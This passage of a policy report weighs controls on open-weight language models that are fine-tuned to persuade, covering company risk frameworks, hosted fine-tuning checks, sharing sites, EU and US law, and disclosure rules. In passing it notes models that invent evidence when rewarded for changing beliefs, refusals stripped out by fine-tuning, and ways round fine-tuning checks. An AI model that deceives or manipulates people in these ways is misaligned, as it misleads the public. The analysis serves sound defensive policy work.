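OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

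The study did not cover persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its list of tracked severe risks four months earlier. The list then had three kinds of risk, and the researchers tested two. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from the danger level.

A worst-case test of persuasion would need different methods from the hacking tests, where letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps brought only minor gains. In the *Science* experiments, choosing among drafts was the method that worked, but it required a reward model trained on conversations with people. A tester who reused the hacking methods could miss the largest known gain from persuasion post-training. A large developer could afford the better test, since paying for as many conversations as the *Science* reward model needed would take only a small fraction of the budget that OpenAI imagined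 for its attacker.

The result would be most useful when compared with that of an existing open model instructed to stress facts and evidence, since any operator can use such a model and instructions for free. If the retrained model did no better, withholding it would achieve little.

### What developers' frameworks say about persuasion

A test can prevent a harmful release only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Several companies have published frameworks that set out which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It rated each from "low" to "critical". By April 2025, when the company stopped testing specifically for persuasion, its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios'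 *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a realistic scenario for the harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

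OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not say which ones it fails. It probably fails on severity, since even a successful influence campaign would rarely kill thousands of people. It may also fail the last criterion, because most of the opinion change in experiments fades within months, although an election result remains in force long after the opinions that produced it have faded.

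The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a "research category", its label for possible severe risks that it does not yet track. This is a good objection, because if nobody can yet measure dangerous persuasion reliably, that is a reason for more research. OpenAI did say it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities outside the framework. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

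Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. For open-weight models, the change is smaller than his criticism suggests, because OpenAI still treats publishing a model's weights as a reason for a new assessment and expects its testers to fine-tune the model if outsiders will be able to. But these rules apply only to the risks that the framework tracks, so they no longer require testers to fine-tune a model for persuasion.

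OpenAI (2026) addressed persuasion again in May 2026 in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which it defines to include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes levels of ability for the other three risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it has no levels for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory", so no result on a persuasion test would automatically stop it from publishing a model's weights.

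In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the change to a model called Astra, which had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. This link to cybersecurity gives little reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework's list of tracked categories.

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

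The framework sets no number of points or percentage of people for this. That leaves Google a lot of discretion, but a single number might be worse because persuasion benchmarks rank models so differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, including threat models and testing by outsiders. Its tests of safeguards against misuse concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

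Google recommends protecting the weights of a model that reaches its manipulation threshold against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends stronger protection for models that could greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Google's framework still allows the company to publish the weights of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

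Google would still have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release. But most of the measures it lists for this purpose, such as monitoring, user verification and action against accounts, stop working once people run the model themselves.

### How much one developer can achieve

These frameworks do not bind other companies, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Z.AI helped produce the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, written specifically for open-weight models, but Alibaba does not attach its usage policy to Qwen.

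Open models trail the best closed ones by months. In August 2025, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in Wallace and colleagues' biology tests and came close to o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

For persuasion, the gap may matter even less. The field experiment on universal basic income used an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, by default, and a single overt conversation was highly persuasive. An operator who could not get the latest American model would still have a persuasive model to use. One company that keeps its weights private therefore protects the public only a little, unless its model is much more persuasive than any that people can already download.

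A developer could instead host a model for a few months before publishing the weights, and watch for influence campaigns and scams while it can still ban the users responsible. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better response to manipulation than testing beforehand, but the developer of an open model can only do this monitoring while the model is exclusively hosted. Researchers and small companies would get the weights later, and propagandists could wait for them. But the developer would have some evidence about real misuse before publishing the weights, which it can't undo.

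### Checks on hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, customers upload their training data but never receive the weights. The provider can inspect the data, check who the customer is and test the finished model. It can also shut the model down if it later discovers misuse. These controls apply only to customers of that service.

To notice some harmful changes, a provider has to test the finished model as well as inspect the training data. Chang and colleagues trained a model on arguments about harmless topics, and it became much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. A filter for harmful text would probably have passed those arguments.

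Testing the finished model can also fail to detect a problem. In the *Science* experiments, the researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a reward model that only scored replies. A test of its refusals or its persuasiveness would therefore have found nothing unusual, even though it made another company's model more persuasive.

A check on the purpose of the training would have been better. The data consisted of tens of thousands of conversations about politics, each with a measure of how much the participant's opinion had changed. An employee who looked at a sample could have worked out what the model was for. The pattern of use was also distinctive, because the system sent 12 drafts for scoring each time it replied to a participant.

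But the same data and pattern of use could come from a health department looking for the clearest message about vaccination, or from academics, as in this case. The provider would therefore need to ask customers who they are and how they plan to use the model. OpenAI already lists "trust-based access", which limits a model to people unlikely to misuse it, among its possible safeguards against severe harm. For persuasion, a provider could reserve such checks for customers who train on measured changes in opinion or behaviour. Most companies that fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions would then be unaffected. Small campaign groups and independent researchers would find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy.

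It is unclear how strictly providers check in practice, but some evidence suggests that a determined customer can get past their checks. Kowal and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-4o's remaining refusals by fine-tuning it, which they had to do through a hosted service because the model's weights are closed.

These checks lose most of their value once an open model can serve as the reward model. The operator could then train and run the whole system without any provider seeing the data or the scoring requests. The task does not obviously require a closed model, and researchers who train persuaders against simulated listeners already use open models to produce the reward.

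Researchers could estimate how long checks on hosted fine-tuning will remain useful by training an open model on the same conversations and comparing its predictions with GPT-4o's. If the open model were nearly as accurate, these checks would stop only operators who chose the convenience of a hosted model over the secrecy of running their own.

### Sites that share modified models

Many people who use a modified model did not modify it themselves. The operators of the CopyCop network, for example, probably use other people's versions of Llama. Websites such as Hugging Face make these models easy to find. A site can delete a model, label it, hide it from search results, or require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading it.

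Such rules apply to people who upload models to the site or download them from it. They don't affect existing copies, and someone can upload a deleted model elsewhere. The rules could still deter people who lack the skill to modify a model or the patience to search for one, but a professional network like CopyCop would probably keep its own copies.

Deleting every model that lacks refusals would be a crude policy, because some have legitimate uses. Wallace and colleagues cite several "uncensored" models, including R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Safety researchers also need models without refusals, for example to measure how persuasive a model is when it follows instructions to persuade. A site could reasonably treat a model that its creator advertises for romance scams differently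 from one that just answers more questions.

The best target for restrictions by sharing sites may be reward models trained on real people's opinion changes, which are rarer than uncensored models. Such a reward model takes a lot of money and thousands of participants to produce, but costs nothing to copy. If somebody published a good one, every small operator could skip the most expensive step. The same applies to large collections of conversations labelled with their effect on opinion, which Hackenburg and colleagues have mostly withheld. Sites could restrict both to verified researchers. This would inconvenience far fewer people than banning all uncensored models, but would work only until the first copy leaked.

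### What European law covers

Several provisions of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act affect persuasive models, but most do not cover a small open model that someone fine-tunes at home.

Under the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing systemic risks, and Dementaviciute and colleagues note that these include harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework but later listed manipulation in the document it wrote partly to follow the Code. This has not yet led to a threshold or a commitment to test for persuasion before release.

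The Code's safety commitments apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7.5 × 10²³ operations, about a thirteenth of that threshold. The 405B version took about 50 times as many as the 8B, which puts it above the threshold. The Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

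Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, including uses of systems released under an open-source licence. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". It would very likely cover a chatbot that frightens a confused pensioner into emptying a bank account, but probably not one that uses misleading arguments to move thousands of voters by 3 points each, because it is hard to identify a significant harm to any one voter.

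Akbulut and colleagues note that they cannot ethically cause serious harm in their experiments, and suggest that minor harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. A legal test for significant harm could miss influence that does only minor harm to each person.

The Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It exempts tools that voters never deal with directly, such as campaign-organising software. These rules fit persuasive chatbots better than the Article 5 bans do, but they take effect later, and a covert foreign operator is unlikely to obey them.

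### The compute test for people who modify a model

Someone who fine-tunes a model can become legally responsible for the result as its provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common approximation for the computation needed to train a model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

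Take 9,270 conversations of about 2,000 tokens each, which is close to the size of the collection that Hackenburg and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. Together they contain about 18.5 million tokens. Training an 8B model on them once takes

6 × 8 billion × 18.5 million ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of the compute originally used to train Llama 3.1 8B is about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The fine-tuning used about 1/280,000 of that threshold, and a thousand passes over the same conversations would still use only about 1/280 of it.

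A larger model would make little difference, because the number of parameters affects both the original training and the fine-tuning and so cancels out of the comparison. The result depends on the amount of text. To reach a third, somebody would have to fine-tune Llama on about 5 trillion tokens, far more than any plausible collection of persuasive conversations would contain.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold low enough to cover this example would also cover a shop that fine-tunes a model on 9,270 conversations with its customers. It would still miss operators who leave the persuading model unchanged and use a reward model to choose among its drafts.

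A rule based on purpose would be more precise than the compute test. For example, it could apply to anyone who trains a model on measured changes in people's political opinions and then uses it on the public. Honest campaigns and companies could comply by keeping records and testing for deception. Regulators would struggle to detect anyone who lied about their purpose, but the compute test doesn't detect them either.

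### American policy

The United States has no comparable control on open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, partly so that American models would be used around the world. As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to prohibit developers from publishing a model on the grounds that it is persuasive. Such a law would face a serious constitutional challenge, since the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including when it is anonymous or misleading.

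California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI describes severe harm under its legal framework as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An influence campaign would rarely cause either in a way that anyone could trace to one model. The Act also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times the number used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

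The law could still help indirectly by making the largest companies describe their testing in public. But for a small model fine-tuned to persuade, the American rules that matter most are those on fraud, elections, telephone calls and undisclosed bots. These rules apply to what operators do, whichever model they use.

### What restrictions would cost

Restricting open models would make persuasion harder to study. Hackenburg and colleagues needed Llama's weights to compare the same model with and without their own training. Wei and colleagues needed open weights to find out how rewarding a model for changing beliefs leads it to invent evidence. A closed model can also change without notice, and outsiders can't examine an update such as the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive. With an open model, researchers can keep a copy and repeat a test years later.

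Open models also reduce the power of a few companies over political argument. If only three or four companies could offer capable chatbots, their decisions about which arguments to allow would affect every campaign, charity and newspaper that used one. Someone inside such a company could also slant the answers of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, who would have few alternatives. Someone running a downloaded model, by contrast, has to find an audience.

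People who defend against manipulation also benefit from open weights. A bank can run a scam detector on customers' messages without sending the messages to another company. A newspaper can search a leaked archive for coordinated propaganda, and an election authority can build a tool for a language that commercial providers neglect. A release rule that allowed these uses but excluded CopyCop would be difficult to write, because both need a model that reads and writes well.

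These benefits come mostly from general-purpose models, so they do not always justify release. Hardly anyone outside research needs a model optimised to change political opinions by any means, and a developer can release general-purpose models without releasing one of those. The decision would be harder for a general-purpose model that became far more persuasive than existing models after a little cheap training in a worst-case test. No published result shows such a model so far.

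### Rules on delivery

Governments and platforms can also regulate how persuasive messages reach people. These rules apply whether the operator uses a downloaded model, a commercial service or human staff, so they don't depend on who controls a model's weights.

Disclosure is the simplest example. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbot developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California has prohibited some undisclosed bots since 2019, including those used to influence people's votes by misleading them into thinking the bot is human.

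A bot labelled as AI can still persuade people, as the *Nature* experiments on elections showed. Disclosure mainly gives people the chance to leave the conversation or check what they hear. Requiring disclosure also gives authorities grounds to act against a hidden bot without deciding whether its arguments are true. That matters for models that persuade with accurate facts, since rules against misinformation would not apply to them.

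OpenAI supports another kind of disclosure, in which files carry a record of their origin, and has worked with lawmakers in Florida and California on such rules. This works better for photographs and videos than for text, which anyone can copy without the record. Users of an open model could also leave the record out.

Checks on fake accounts are more promising against covert campaigns, because they reduce how many people a campaign reaches. In the earlier example, a campaign that texts a million voters won about 3,600 supporters with an ordinary model and 5,400 with one that had persuasion post-training. A perfect control on fine-tuning would reduce the 5,400 to 3,600, a fall of one third. If phone companies instead blocked half of the messages, the number would fall further, to 2,700. Blocking messages would also work against campaigns that never trained a model.

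The assumption of half is generous, because operators would respond by sending more messages or opening new accounts. But there is some evidence that removing accounts early can work. Early suspension by X probably explains why none of the Chinese accounts that Linvill identified had attracted any engagement. X also misses some accounts, including those in the automated network that he and Warren had found earlier.

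Requiring everyone to show a passport would mainly harm people with good reasons to hide their identity, such as dissidents and victims of abuse, and would create a valuable target for hackers. Limiting how many strangers a new account can contact would be less intrusive and would hardly affect someone who mostly talks to friends.

Delivery rules have a gap when users themselves install an assistant that secretly favours one side, because it needs no fake accounts and may be openly labelled as AI. To close the gap, the rules would have to require disclosure of who is paying for the persuasion and on which subjects. In the eight-week field experiment, such an assistant had very little effect, which makes this gap less urgent than undisclosed bots and fraud.

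| Control | Whom it binds | What it could stop | Cost to legitimate users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case test before release | Developers that choose to run one | Release of a model that becomes unusually persuasive after training | Later release | OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity, not persuasion |
| Keeping weights private | One developer | Modified copies of that model | Less research, competition and private use | Capable open models are already available |
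| Hosting before release | One developer | Release of a model that is already attracting serious misuse | A delay of some months | Untested for persuasion |
| Checks on hosted fine-tuning | Customers of the service | Persuaders and reward models trained there | Extra questions, and refusals for some small groups | Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's refusals despite any checks |
| Limits on sharing sites | People who upload and download there | Easy access to trained reward models and scam models | Loss of some harmless uncensored models | Existing copies keep working |
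| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the largest models that sign it | Release without any assessment of manipulation | Small | OpenAI now lists manipulation, but has set no threshold |
| Article 5 of the EU's Act | Developers and users in the EU | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Small | Fits fraud much better than political persuasion |
| EU compute test | People who modify a model | Almost no persuasion post-training | Small at the present threshold | The example is about 280,000 times too small |
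| Disclosure of AI | Operators who obey the law | Chatbots that pose as people | Small | Participants who knew about the AI still changed their preferences |
| Checks on fake accounts | Social networks and phone companies | Much of a covert campaign's reach | Mistaken bans and less anonymity | At least 59 accounts on X attracted no engagement, but networks miss others |
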